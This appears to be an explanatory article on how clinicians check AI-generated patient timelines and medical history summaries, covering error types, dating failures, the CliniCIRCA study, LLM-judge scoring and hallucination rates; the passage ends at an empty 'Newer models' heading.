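# How clinicians check AI-generated patient timelines and medical history summaries

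## Patient timelines, the software that writes them, and the clinician's check

An AI-generated patient timeline is a list of dated events from one person's medical history, such as diagnoses, operations, hospital stays and changes of medicine. A large language model ("the model" from here on), a kind of AI that reads and writes text, compiles the list from that person's health record. Hospitals and general practices also use these models to write summaries in prose. They rely on a doctor or another trained member of staff to check both timelines and summaries. The check matters because the models make mistakes, and a mistaken sentence reads as fluently as a correct one.

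### What a health record holds

The electronic health record ("the record") is the digital store of a patient's notes, results, prescriptions and letters. Many people contribute to it. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of three patients in Norway with complex illnesses. The records went back as far as 27 years and contained admission notes, progress notes, nursing reports, laboratory reports, discharge summaries, GP notes and, for two of the patients, notes from municipal care services.

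In a patient's record, each encounter gets its own document and each author writes separately. The text is therefore ordered by time and author rather than by illness, and the history of one chronic disease may be scattered across hundreds of notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) traces this layout to the paper chart.

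Records have also become very long. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to emergency doctors at a large health system in Wisconsin. In 2006, the year the records system went live, the median patient arrived with 5 notes, or 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one patient in five had more text than *Moby Dick*. The count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other organisations, so doctors have even more to read. By contrast, across all the adult patients in Steinkamp and colleagues' data from Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, the median record was only 4,285 words. Very long records belong disproportionately to older patients and those admitted to hospital.

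Much of the text in patients' notes is repeated. Steinkamp and colleagues analyzed 104 million notes and counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. They found that 50.1% of all words were duplicated. Slightly more than half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest came from other authors' notes. The method misses paraphrase, so the true share is probably higher.

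Clinicians paste important facts from earlier notes into today's so that the facts don't get buried. But copied text can make an old event look new. For example, "awaiting biopsy" may still appear in a note written months after the biopsy. Copying also carries mistakes into later notes.

Healio's *Physicians spend 16 minutes using EHR for each patient encounter* (2020) reports an analysis of about 100 million encounters in which US physicians spent an average of 5 minutes and 22 seconds per encounter on chart review, which means reading what was already in the record. Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues (2024) found in *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* that ambulatory physicians spent 1.1 hours on chart review for every eight hours of scheduled patient care.

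Complicated patients' records take longer to review. Emén and colleagues gave 29 physicians three records of 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages, together with summaries that a physician had prepared by hand. The physicians worked outside clinic hours, with no time limit on any one case. On average, a review took 24 minutes and 20 seconds, and the physician opened 8.3 of the original notes.

### Chart summaries, timelines and hospital courses

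A chart summary is a short account of a patient's history that software writes from existing records. Clinicians mostly use it to orient themselves before they see a patient. Tessa Cook, a radiologist at Penn Medicine, describes this use in *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data* (Otto, 2026). She types a question about why a patient has come for a heart scan and gets back the cardiac history and the tests so far.

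A patient timeline summarizes a chart as dated events in chronological order. Emén and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that snapshot summaries are suited to quickly judging a patient's present state, while timelines are suited to following a disease over months or years. A timeline can show details that a snapshot leaves unclear, such as whether a rash appeared before or after a new drug. It also gives the reviewer more to check, because each entry includes both an event and a date.

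The hospital course is narrower because it covers only one hospital stay. It is part of the discharge summary, and the GP and other clinicians who take over the patient's care depend on it. The doctor who has to produce it may have met the patient only shortly before discharge, even after a long and complicated stay, as Stanford University (2026) reports of a physician there. The hospital course becomes a permanent part of the record, unlike a chart summary that is read before a visit and then closed.

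People often confuse AI-generated timelines and summaries with the work of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft a note. Scribes are more familiar, and Otto reports that more than 1,200 Penn Medicine staff use them. A doctor checking a scribe's draft can compare it with a recent memory of the consultation, while a doctor checking a chart summary may never have read the notes behind it. Findings about how well doctors correct scribes' drafts should therefore be applied to record summaries only with caution.

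### The systems in use in 2026

The most widely used tool is Insights, a chart summary tool from Epic Systems, the American company whose record software runs in many large US hospitals. In early 2026, Epic reported that Insights was used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November 2025 figure. Epic's count is of uses, not clinicians. *Real Results Right Now*, also from Epic, reports that more than 85% of customers use Epic AI, but that includes tools unrelated to summaries.

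Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested an early version of Epic's summariser at UC San Diego Health in 2024. It read discharge summaries and notes by emergency and outpatient physicians. It could handle only 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process), including its own answer. Patterson and colleagues counted about 98,000 tokens in the median emergency record. One physician complained that the limit had cut the summary down to two notes. Newer models accept far more text, so that limit is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, but a reviewer still needs to know which documents the software read.

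Some hospitals have built their own software. Stanford's ChatEHR loads the record into the model and lets clinicians ask it questions, after they choose which kinds of data to include and what period to cover. In mid-January 2026, about 1,450 of roughly 7,000 eligible clinicians were using it, according to a press report in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). By July, Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page listed more than 3,400 active users and over 150,000 sessions for all purposes, including summaries.

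Penn Medicine's Chart Hero works in a similar way but was still on trial in January, when counts of its testers ranged from 30 (Otto) to around 70 (the press report). The organisation's *Chart Hero* page lists patient history, preparation for new patients and general summaries as the tool's most frequent uses. A university hospital in Brussels has gone further with an assistant it built itself. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) reports 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations in five months, after a pilot in which summarising was among the most common tasks.

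Stanford University's doctors also had a home-built tool, MedAgentBrief, which summarised hospital stays. The hospital switched it off in April 2026 because its record software supplier was about to introduce a similar tool.

In England the typical product is more limited and reads the letters that hospitals send to GPs. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025) found tools for processing such documents in 197 of the roughly 650 practices in the South East, and separately counted scribes in 222. Suppliers provided the numbers, and some did not reply. The document-processing category also combines software that condenses letters with software that only files and codes them. One supplier, OneAdvanced, now sells a "Clinical Summarisation Agent" as an add-on to its document system. Digital Health's *AI agents in GP practices could save NHS £75m annually* reports that the document system is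 in more than 2,500 practices. These practices are the potential market for the agent, and the figure does not show how many use it now.

Official counts also miss AI tools that doctors obtain themselves. RCGP's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* describes a poll of over 2,100 UK GPs. In that poll, 11% used only AI tools they had obtained independently, such as ChatGPT, and another 4% used both these and tools from their practice. The poll covered all kinds of tasks, so it gives no figure for summaries.

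English hospitals are also starting to use AI to draft discharge summaries. NHS England's own tool was live at the Chelsea and Westminster trust in London by April 2026, according to EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool* (2026).

### What can be wrong with a summary

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) sorted errors into omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies. Timelines need a fourth category for dating errors.

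An omission is a clinically important fact that is in the record but not in the summary. For example, a physician in Kahl and colleagues' study noticed that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. The summary left this out, even though the model's input included the note that mentioned it.

A hallucination is a statement in a summary that nothing in the record supports, such as a penicillin allergy that no note, letter or prescription mentions.

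An inaccuracy is a fact that the record contains but the summary states incorrectly. In another of Kahl and colleagues' cases, a cardiology note described the narrowing of a heart valve as severe, and the summary called it moderate. They classified this error as a hallucination. The terminology isn't settled, so two studies can report different hallucination rates simply because they define the term differently.

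A dating error puts a real event at the wrong time. Suppose a patient had pneumonia in January 2023, and a doctor copied the phrase "pneumonia last month" from a February 2023 note into a June 2026 note. A model that uses the later note's date will place the illness in May 2026, and the timeline will show an old infection as a recent one.

### When a person checks

A clinician's first chance to check a summary comes before she acts on it. She reads it ahead of a visit and opens the original note if something in the summary would change the treatment. Kahl and colleagues hold the physician responsible for this check. However, she doesn't sign anything to record it, and on a busy morning it may be only a glance.

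A draft that will enter the record gets a more formal check, because someone has to approve it. At Chelsea and Westminster, the practitioner responsible for the patient is supposed to review each discharge document in full. In general practice, the reviewer may not be a doctor. Chiddingfold Surgery's *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026), a notice to patients, says that trained practice staff review every code and update the software suggests.

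Hospitals can also audit summaries before they release a tool and while it is in use, as UW Health in Wisconsin does. *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (WisBusiness, 2026) describes the research behind UW Health's audit method. Seven physicians graded summaries of real records, and each review took about 10 minutes. An audit during use comes too late for a patient whom a bad summary has already harmed, but it can reveal a fault that recurs across hundreds of summaries, which no single reader would recognise as a pattern.

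### Why a full check defeats the purpose

To be certain that a summary is correct and complete, the reviewer has to read the record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Clinicians don't have time for a full check in ordinary practice. At 250 words a minute, the median emergency record of 2022 takes just under four hours to read. Patterson and colleagues estimate that an emergency physician who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes for each, including examination and treatment. An average chart review lasts 5 minutes and 22 seconds, enough to read a little over 2% of that record at the same speed. A UW Health review took 10 minutes, nearly double the average, but those physicians were also filling in a scorecard, which a clinician at work would not do.

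Omissions take more work to check for than hallucinations or inaccuracies. To check a statement for hallucination or inaccuracy, the reviewer looks for its support in the record. Source links, which connect a statement to the passage it came from, make this quick, and the work grows only with the length of the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reviewer looking for omissions has no statement to start from, and so must go through the record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. That work grows with the length of the record. Clinicians' evaluations so far have found omissions more often than hallucinations.

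In fairness, clinicians did not read the whole record before the software arrived either. Emén and colleagues' physicians, with time to spare, opened about eight notes in records of a thousand pages or more. A half-checked summary should therefore be compared with a hurried skim of the record, and the summary may well be better. Kahl and colleagues take roughly this view, recommending the summary as a starting point when time is short but not as a replacement for reading the chart.

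A doctor's experience in Stanford University's trial lends some support to the reply. She said the tool didn't save her much time, but one summary drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the admission but which the GP needed to know about. She found the tool most valuable for complex patients she had met only shortly before they went home. With those patients, however, a doctor is also least able to notice what a summary has left out.

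## How software dates and orders events, and how it gets them wrong

A record files each note under the date it was written. A timeline has to show when things happened to the patient, which is often a different date. A clinic letter from June may mention that morning's blood test, a fall in May and an operation in 1998, and only the blood test belongs in June. The software therefore has to work out a date for most events, usually by counting from a date it already has, called the temporal anchor. For "three days before admission", the anchor is the admission date.

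Some developers give a model all the patient's documents at once and ask for a finished timeline. Others divide the work into steps and run a model or a simpler program at each one. Both approaches involve the same decisions, but a stepwise system leaves intermediate results that people can inspect, so it is easier to see where an error began.

### From notes to a timeline

The software first extracts events from the text. Yao, Goldner and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text*, did this for cancer drugs with a small model they had trained to mark drug names in hospital notes. A plain list of drug names can do the same job, but it matches the text literally. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025*, found that their list had labelled a breathing test as chemotherapy because someone had typed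 "FEC", the name of a three-drug cancer treatment, instead of "FVC", a measure of lung capacity. The list also missed a drug misspelled as "interfuron" because it had no entry for that spelling.

The software also has to find time expressions, such as "7/20/2012" or "yesterday". The program that Yao, Goldner and colleagues used found 84% of the expressions that human annotators had marked in a set of test notes, but 43% of the expressions it returned were ones the annotators had not marked. Layout can also cause errors, because some doctors write a date as a heading with several sentences under it. In one note, the heading "July through December 2055" (the researchers had altered the dates) stood above an account of twelve treatment cycles, and the software failed to connect the date with the drugs used in the last four.

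Next, the software ties each event to a time and records how the two are related. For a cancer drug, the date may be when treatment began, when it ended, or a day on which the patient received it. If the software loses this detail, "Taxol stopped on 15 December" becomes "Taxol, 15 December", and the reader can't tell that treatment ended. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' trained model often used the general label, which says only that the patient received the drug that day, because most of its training examples had that label. Llama 2, an older model that Yao, Goldner and colleagues tested, made the opposite error and reported too many starts and stops. For one group of patients with colorectal cancer, it produced 381 starts and 281 stops, while the annotators had 82 and 73.

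Many events in clinical notes have nothing nearby to show when they happened, so software tends to give them the date of the note or the admission. If a June 2026 letter lists "hip replacement" among past operations, the timeline may show a hip replacement in June 2026. Similarly, "history of depression" in an admission note can become a new episode on the day of admission.

Even the timestamps on laboratory results and prescriptions can be misleading. In *Text Knows What, Tables Know When*, Kumar, Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that a timestamp may record when a doctor ordered a test, when a nurse took the sample or when the result came back. Suppose a surgeon takes a biopsy on 2 March, treatment starts on 5 March and the laboratory reports on 9 March. A timeline that dates the biopsy by the report's timestamp will show treatment starting before the biopsy.

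Software has to calculate the dates that relative phrases refer to. In a note of 29 April 2022, for example, "yesterday" means 28 April. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used a rule-based converter called Timenorm for this and found two kinds of mistake. In a note of 10 February 2013, Timenorm converted "January 9" to 9 January 2012, a year too early. In a note of 15 January 2013, it converted "last week" to 8 January, which is falsely precise because the phrase covers seven days and the doctor didn't specify one.

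A developer's instructions can also produce false precision. Wang and Weiss (2025), in *A Large-Language Model Framework for Relative Timeline Extraction from PubMed Case Reports*, asked models to give every event a time in hours, and to estimate it from medical knowledge and neighbouring events when the text contained no timing. This suits research on large collections of patients, but in a timeline for a clinician, an estimated "−72 hours" would look the same as a documented one.

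Copied text can lead software to a wrong date even when its arithmetic is correct. If a note of 10 May contains "day 3 of antibiotics", the course began on 8 May. If a doctor pastes that phrase into the note of 12 May without updating it, the software calculates a start date of 10 May. The timeline may then show the course starting two days late, or show two courses when the patient had one.

The software then has to merge duplicates, since a patient's notes mention the same event many times. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' system listed one drug under three names, "il2", "il-2" and "interleukin-2", all on the same date. Notes can also conflict. Yao, Goldner and colleagues describe one note in which a physician discusses stopping a treatment because of side effects, and another in which the patient receives three more cycles. The merging program has to pick one version, and a reader who sees only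 the timeline won't know the notes disagreed. Merging also does little to remove mistakes. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues pooled the output of three versions of their system, the combined timelines scored lower than those of any single version.

Sorting events is simple once they all have dates, but any earlier mistakes carry over into the timeline. Suppose a patient started a new drug on 10 January 2013 and developed a rash on the 12th, and a note written on the 15th mentions a rash "last week". Timenorm would date the rash to the 8th. The timeline would then show the rash before the drug, and a doctor might wrongly rule out the drug as the cause.

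When the notes don't show which event came first, the software should leave the order open. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, tested this on artificial notes by deleting the wording that showed whether a diagnosis or a treatment came first. Nothing in the edited notes indicated that anything was missing. Mistral Small 3.2 gave an order for 75.6% of the notes before the edit and still gave one for 27.7% afterwards. BioClinicalBERT, a smaller model trained for the task, always gave an answer, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. When Andrew added a sentence about missing timing to otherwise unchanged notes, Mistral gave no answers. Mistral seems to respond more reliably when a note states that evidence is missing than when the evidence is simply absent, and real notes rarely include such a statement.

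Some systems finish by rewriting the timeline as prose. This step can put a discharge-day event under the admission date, or drop the word "approximately" and so present an estimate as a fact.

### CliniCIRCA: a count of the errors in 52 timelines

*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most detailed count of these errors. CliniCIRCA is a three-stage system in which a model splits a discharge summary into small events, gives each one a date and a label for how certain the date is, and writes a chronological account. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for all three stages.

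The researchers took 52 discharge summaries, averaging 1,774 words, from a public collection of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Every patient had a psychiatric diagnosis code, although 23 of the 52 were in hospital mainly for medical or surgical reasons. The model also received each patient's dates of birth, admission and discharge as anchors. It had to choose one of four time labels for each event.

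| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The event's own text contains a date | Surgery "on 2000-01-01" |
| Approximate | The date follows from an anchor or from another part of the note | "Quit smoking 7 years ago", with admission in 2010, becomes 2003 |
| Pre-admission | The event came before the admission or was already continuing, and no date can be worked out | "History of depression" |
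| Indeterminate | None of the other labels fits | An ultrasound recommended "at some point" |

The labels help prevent false precision. The model's instructions include the rule that "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one". The smoker's entry, for example, has only a year because the note doesn't support a month or day.

Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 15,891 events. Human reviewers, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, compared every event with its discharge summary and corrected 629 errors, 608 of which were in dates and time labels. The other 21 included seven hallucinations and several cases in which the model had turned a doctor's doubt into a firm statement. The reviewers found only one missing event, a date of birth.

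The average timeline had 306 events, so an error rate of 4% works out at about 12 errors per patient. Reviewers found at least one time error in 50 of the 52 timelines. A timeline for a busy clinic would be much shorter, but one with 20 entries and the same error rate would still have a 55% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent.

Some of these errors are harmless. In 175 cases, the model gave a date to something that should have had the pre-admission label. Twenty-four of these were demographic facts, such as "37-year-old woman", and dating them to the day of admission does no harm to patients. The other 151 were medicines that patients had been taking before they came in. Dating a home medicine to the admission can make it look like a new prescription, which could mislead a doctor trying to work out what caused a new symptom.

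One patient, who had lived with quadriplegia for about thirty years, became depressed during a three-week stay, when their breathing also deteriorated. Gemini correctly placed the depression within the stay. Labeling it as pre-admission would have made it look like part of the patient's long-standing history and hidden its link with the breathing problem.

The study's error rate is probably lower than the rate in ordinary use. Each timeline came from a single discharge summary, which a doctor had written as an account of the stay, so the system never had to merge duplicates from different notes, settle conflicts between authors or recognise text copied from one note to the next. The records come from one American hospital and date from 2001 to 2012. The researchers did the review themselves, and there is no estimate of how many errors they missed.

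### What an LLM judge made of the same timelines

Before the human review, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that looks for errors in another model's output, to choose among eleven models. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's timelines an average of 5.00 out of 5 for completeness, 5.00 for preserving meaning and 4.83 for dates and time labels.

Timelines with these near-perfect scores can still have a dozen errors per patient, because a timeline gets the top score of 5 for dating if its accuracy is at least 95%. A timeline with 306 events can have 15 completely wrong dates and still score 5.

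The judge reported 602 time errors and the human reviewers found 608, but their lists differed. The judge accepted as correct 169 of the 175 events that should have had the pre-admission label. It also reported 200 time errors that the reviewers did not, about two-thirds of which concerned the limits of a date range or a date that was too coarse. A hospital that relied on this judge alone would be unlikely to discover that its software was misdating home medicines.

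The judge's main problem when checking the prose accounts was false alarms. The model wrote the 52 accounts from corrected timelines, so any errors in them were introduced during the writing. The judge reported 262 errors, of which reviewers upheld 39. In one account, only five of the 100 reported errors were real. The reviewers worked from the judge's list, so the accounts may contain more than 39 errors.

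The scores are still of some use for comparing models, since the same judge marked all eleven.

| Model | Completeness (out of 5) | Dates and time labels (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 4.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.00 | 4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.98 | 4.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.98 | 4.50 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.88 | 4.27 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 5.00 | 4.23 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.96 | 3.88 |
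| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.77 | 3.44 |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.98 | 2.67 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.90 | 2.19 |
| Meditron 3 7B | 3.71 | 2.00 |

Nine of the eleven models found nearly all the events, but they differed widely in how well they dated them. MedGemma, which Google built for medical use, scored 4.98 for completeness but only 2.67 for time. This matters to hospitals that run a smaller model on their own computers to protect privacy. A trial that tests only whether the important events are present could pass a model that misdates many of them. The differences among the highest-scoring models are too small to mean much, particularly as Google made both the judge and the winner.

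### How the order can be right and the dates wrong

Researchers often score timelines by concordance, which measures order. They take every pair of events that has a clear order in a human-made reference timeline, and count how many of those pairs the software puts in the same order:

concordance = pairs in the right order ÷ pairs compared

A concordance of 1 means that every pair of events is in the right order, and random ordering gives about 0.5. Suppose a patient had a scan on 1 March 2026, an operation on 10 March and an infection on 20 March. If the software dates all three a year too early, the concordance is still 1 even though every date is wrong.

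Concordance can miss other faults too. Researchers can only compare events that appear in both timelines, so omissions don't lower the score. *PMOA-TTS* (Noroozizadeh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) defines concordance in a way that also excludes pairs of events to which the software gave identical times. Software that assigns half a patient's history to the admission date therefore isn't penalized for failing to order those events relative to one another.

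PMOA-TTS is a collection of timelines that Noroozizadeh and colleagues made from 124,699 published case reports, which are journal articles about a single patient. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1 extracted more than 5.6 million events from the reports. The researchers tested several models against timelines that physicians had made by hand for 20 of the reports. Llama 3.3 ordered events best, with a median concordance of 0.96, but DeepSeek R1 dated them more accurately. All the models were less accurate for events further from the time when the patient sought care, including the older history that clinicians often open a timeline to find.

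Wang and Weiss compared the order and dates of events in timelines by GPT-4 and o1-preview, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, with an expert's timelines for ten case reports. Average concordance in the order of events was 0.95 for o1-preview. But across the versions they tested, 10–20% of the matched events were misdated by at least a week, and 2–7% by at least a year.

Case reports are also easier than hospital notes, because their authors write them for strangers and usually tell the story in order. Kumar and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GLM5 and Qwen3.5, on 40 hospital discharge summaries. Concordance ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, so roughly one pair of events in four or five was in the wrong order. DeepSeek R1, whose concordance on case reports was above 0.9, scored 0.75. The models matched only 25–49% of the events in the reference timelines. That is far below CliniCIRCA's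 near-perfect completeness, but the two studies measured different things. Kumar and colleagues counted a match only when the wording was close to the reference event's, so the software could find an event and still fail to match it.

The same study tested two remedies. Dividing the work into steps seemed to help. With DeepSeek V3.2, the stepwise system matched 49% of events and reached a concordance of 0.77, against 39% and 0.71 when the model did everything in one step. With 40 patients, these figures are rough. Adding timestamps from laboratory, medication and other tables made less difference. Only one of twelve comparisons showed an improvement that chance could not easily explain. One reason is that 35% of the events in the text, such as "pain resolved", had no counterpart in the tables.

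### Timelines from many notes

Fewer studies use whole records than single documents, and the whole-record studies described here used models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rate of a current model on a full record is still unknown.

The best-known tests are two public competitions on cancer drug treatment. In 2024, Yao, Hochheiser and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the 2024 Shared Task on Chemotherapy Treatment Timeline Extraction*, invited teams to build timelines for patients with breast cancer, ovarian cancer or melanoma. The data came from 149 patients at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, with dozens of notes for a typical patient. Each entry in a timeline has three parts: the drug, the date, and whether the drug began, ended or was simply given then. The organisers scored the timelines by F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's entries that are correct)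 with recall (the share of the true entries that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the software produces ten entries, eight of them correct, and the true timeline has sixteen, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. Unlike concordance, F1 penalises omissions and wrong dates as well as invented entries. The penalty for a wrong date depends on the scoring rules. Under the 2024 rules, a date counted as correct if the year and month were right, which may be precise enough for chemotherapy given five years ago but not for last week's antibiotics.

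The best team scored 0.90 when the organisers supplied the drug names and time expressions that human annotators had marked. The best score was 0.70 when teams worked from the raw notes, as hospital software must. Yao, Goldner and colleagues later tested general models on the raw notes without training them for the task. Llama 3.1 scored between 0.38 and 0.56, depending on the type of cancer, and Mixtral scored between 0.15 and 0.27.

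The researchers also traced a sample of their trained system's false entries to their causes. The most common was a wrong relation between a drug and a date. The next most common was a mistake in the reference timeline, where the human annotators had apparently missed something in the notes, so some of the entries counted as false were correct. People who check timelines may also miss events, since these annotators were specialists whose whole task was to find them.

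The 2025 competition required the exact date. Zhang, Sun and colleagues won the raw-notes part with a score of 0.678, using a version of Qwen3-14B they had trained on the competition's data. On a practice set, Qwen3-14B scored 0.418 with instructions alone, 0.595 when it could reason before answering, and 0.644 after training. In *Overview of the 2025 Shared Task on Chemotherapy Treatment Timeline Extraction*, Yao, Hochheiser and colleagues (2025) judged the best results comparable to those of 2024 despite the stricter rule. In *TEAM UAB at Chemotherapy Timelines 2025*, Jain, Coffee and colleagues (2025) tried GPT-4.1-mini, Phi4 and two Qwen3 models and concluded that the work was not yet ready for practical use.

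Tempus, an American company that sells tests and data services for cancer care, used the simpler design, in which a model reads everything at once. In *Patient Records to Timelines*, Selvaraj, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the records of 763 cancer patients, with a median of 139 documents each. Human curators had already extracted 3,839 key facts, such as diagnoses, stages and treatments, from these records. Gemini's timelines gave 76.3% of the facts correctly, left out 17.3% and misrepresented 5.3%. With about five key facts per patient, that is an average of roughly one missing or wrong fact per timeline.

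Selvaraj and colleagues attribute many of the missing facts to the model not having the curators' rules. For example, a diagnosis may emerge over several weeks of scans and biopsies, and the curators had a rule for choosing one date. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help a clinician who takes the date in the timeline as the date of diagnosis. The 5.3% share of misrepresented facts is also uncertain, because an LLM judge, GPT-4o, did the scoring. If it missed wrong but plausible dates, as the CliniCIRCA judge did, the true share would be higher.

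## Missing, invented and altered facts: how often each occurs

The Tempus timelines left out about three times as many key facts as they misrepresented. Most studies of prose summaries also find more omissions than hallucinations, but their figures vary widely. Two published hallucination rates for the same model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, are 1.47% and 42%. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers counted.

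### Three counts of GPT-4's errors

In August and September 2024, Kahl and colleagues had six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians test Epic's summariser on recent patients' records. The physicians commented on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. They found 46 remarks about missing information, 20 about confusing information, 5 about hallucinated or wrong information and 71 favourable ones. Another 27 remarks concerned technical limits, mainly the cap of 8,192 tokens.

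If each remark concerned a different summary, the physicians noticed something missing in 31% of summaries and something false in 3%. The true shares are probably higher, because nobody asked the physicians to compare every statement with the notes. Ratings on Epic's own feedback form were an even less reliable guide, because some summaries that physicians marked as positive also drew a written comment describing a fault. A hospital that counted only the ratings would have missed those faults.

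*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* describes a much closer check. GPT-4 summarized one doctor's note from each of 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department, all by patients who then went home. Two trainee emergency doctors independently compared each summary with its note, which was feasible because the notes had a median of about 800 words. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. They found no errors in 33%, compared with 10% of the summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model.

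The hallucinations behind the 42% figure include 15 cases in which GPT-4 guessed at identifying details the hospital had blacked out of the notes, which would not happen with live records. In 11 other cases GPT-4 invented specialist follow-up, and in 7 it added advice about when to return to the emergency department. When Williams, Bains and colleagues excluded the guesses and the invented follow-up advice in the study's 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, the error-free share rose to 47%. They point out that the advice was often appropriate for the patient. That is a reasonable defence of "come back if you develop a fever", but not of an invented rheumatology appointment, because a GP who reads about one may assume that somebody has made the referral.

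The 1.47% comes from a related task, the work of an AI scribe. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. All of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that develops such software. Fifty doctors took part in checking 450 notes, with two assigned to each. They found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and judged that 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.45%) contained something relevant that the notes had left out. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

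These rates pool 18 experiments of 25 notes each, so they don't describe any single product. Most of the experiments tried different instructions or ways of dividing up the work. One version produced one major hallucination in its 25 notes, and another produced 25. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves.

### From sentences to summaries

A reviewer checks whole summaries, so she needs to know how many of them contain an error. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, the chance that any one sentence is free of them is 0.9853, and the chance that all 29 are free of them is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 29 times, or about 0.65. Therefore:

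share of notes with at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

So a rate of 1.47% per sentence becomes roughly 35% per note, which is not far from the 42% in the emergency department study. The calculation assumes that a hallucination in one sentence does not affect the chance of another in the same note. Errors may instead cluster in notes of difficult consultations, in which case fewer notes would be affected. If every affected note had exactly two hallucinated sentences, the share of affected notes would be 21%. The share could not exceed 42%, because the 450 notes contained only 191 hallucinated sentences.

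Longer summaries are more likely to contain a hallucination. At the same rate per sentence, a ten-sentence summary would have a 14% chance of containing one.

The 1.47% hallucination rate and the 3.45% omission rate also can't be compared with each other, although they often appear side by side. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts. Dividing both counts by the number of notes gives a different comparison.

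| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Published rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Average per note, major errors only | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The published rates make omissions look a little more than twice as common as hallucinations, but per note there were nine omitted sentences for every hallucinated one. The nine-to-one ratio may overstate the difference, because people repeat themselves and one missing fact can count as several omitted sentences. Among major errors, the ratio was about three to one. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on software for detecting hallucinations, suggests that errors per document are a better measure of risk in discharge summaries than errors per sentence.

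### What counts as missing, and how hard anyone looks

Clinicians often disagree about which missing facts are important enough to count as omissions. Lin and colleagues (November 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 admissions, used software to pick out ten possible omissions from each, and asked two experienced clinicians to judge them separately. On average, at least one clinician considered 5.64 of the ten to be clinically meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 2.84. A study with a single reviewer could have reported any average between those two figures.

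Neither figure is a full count, because the clinicians saw only the ten candidates for each summary and other omissions could have gone unnoticed. But each candidate came with a short explanation of its place in the patient's illness, which may have made it seem more important. The researchers also included no trivial candidates as a control, so they don't know how readily the clinicians would have accepted those.

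Clinicians also find more omissions when they look harder. In Lin and colleagues' study, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 hospital courses. Stanford University's ward trial also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to epocrates, but doctors giving feedback on 100 summaries reported omissions in only 25%. The trial's software had extra steps for refining and checking drafts, which may explain some of the difference. But the ward doctors gave feedback during ordinary work, while the clinicians in Lin's study had a list of possible omissions.

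A reviewer's verdict also depends on which documents she has. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts found 286 unsupported statements in 100 summaries written by doctors and 114 in 100 written by language models. But the experts compared the doctors' summaries with the hospital course alone. The doctors had also seen the patient and the rest of the record, so many of the 286 statements may have been true. Similarly, if a hospital's auditors have fewer documents than the model was given, they will count correct statements as hallucinations.

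### Newer models

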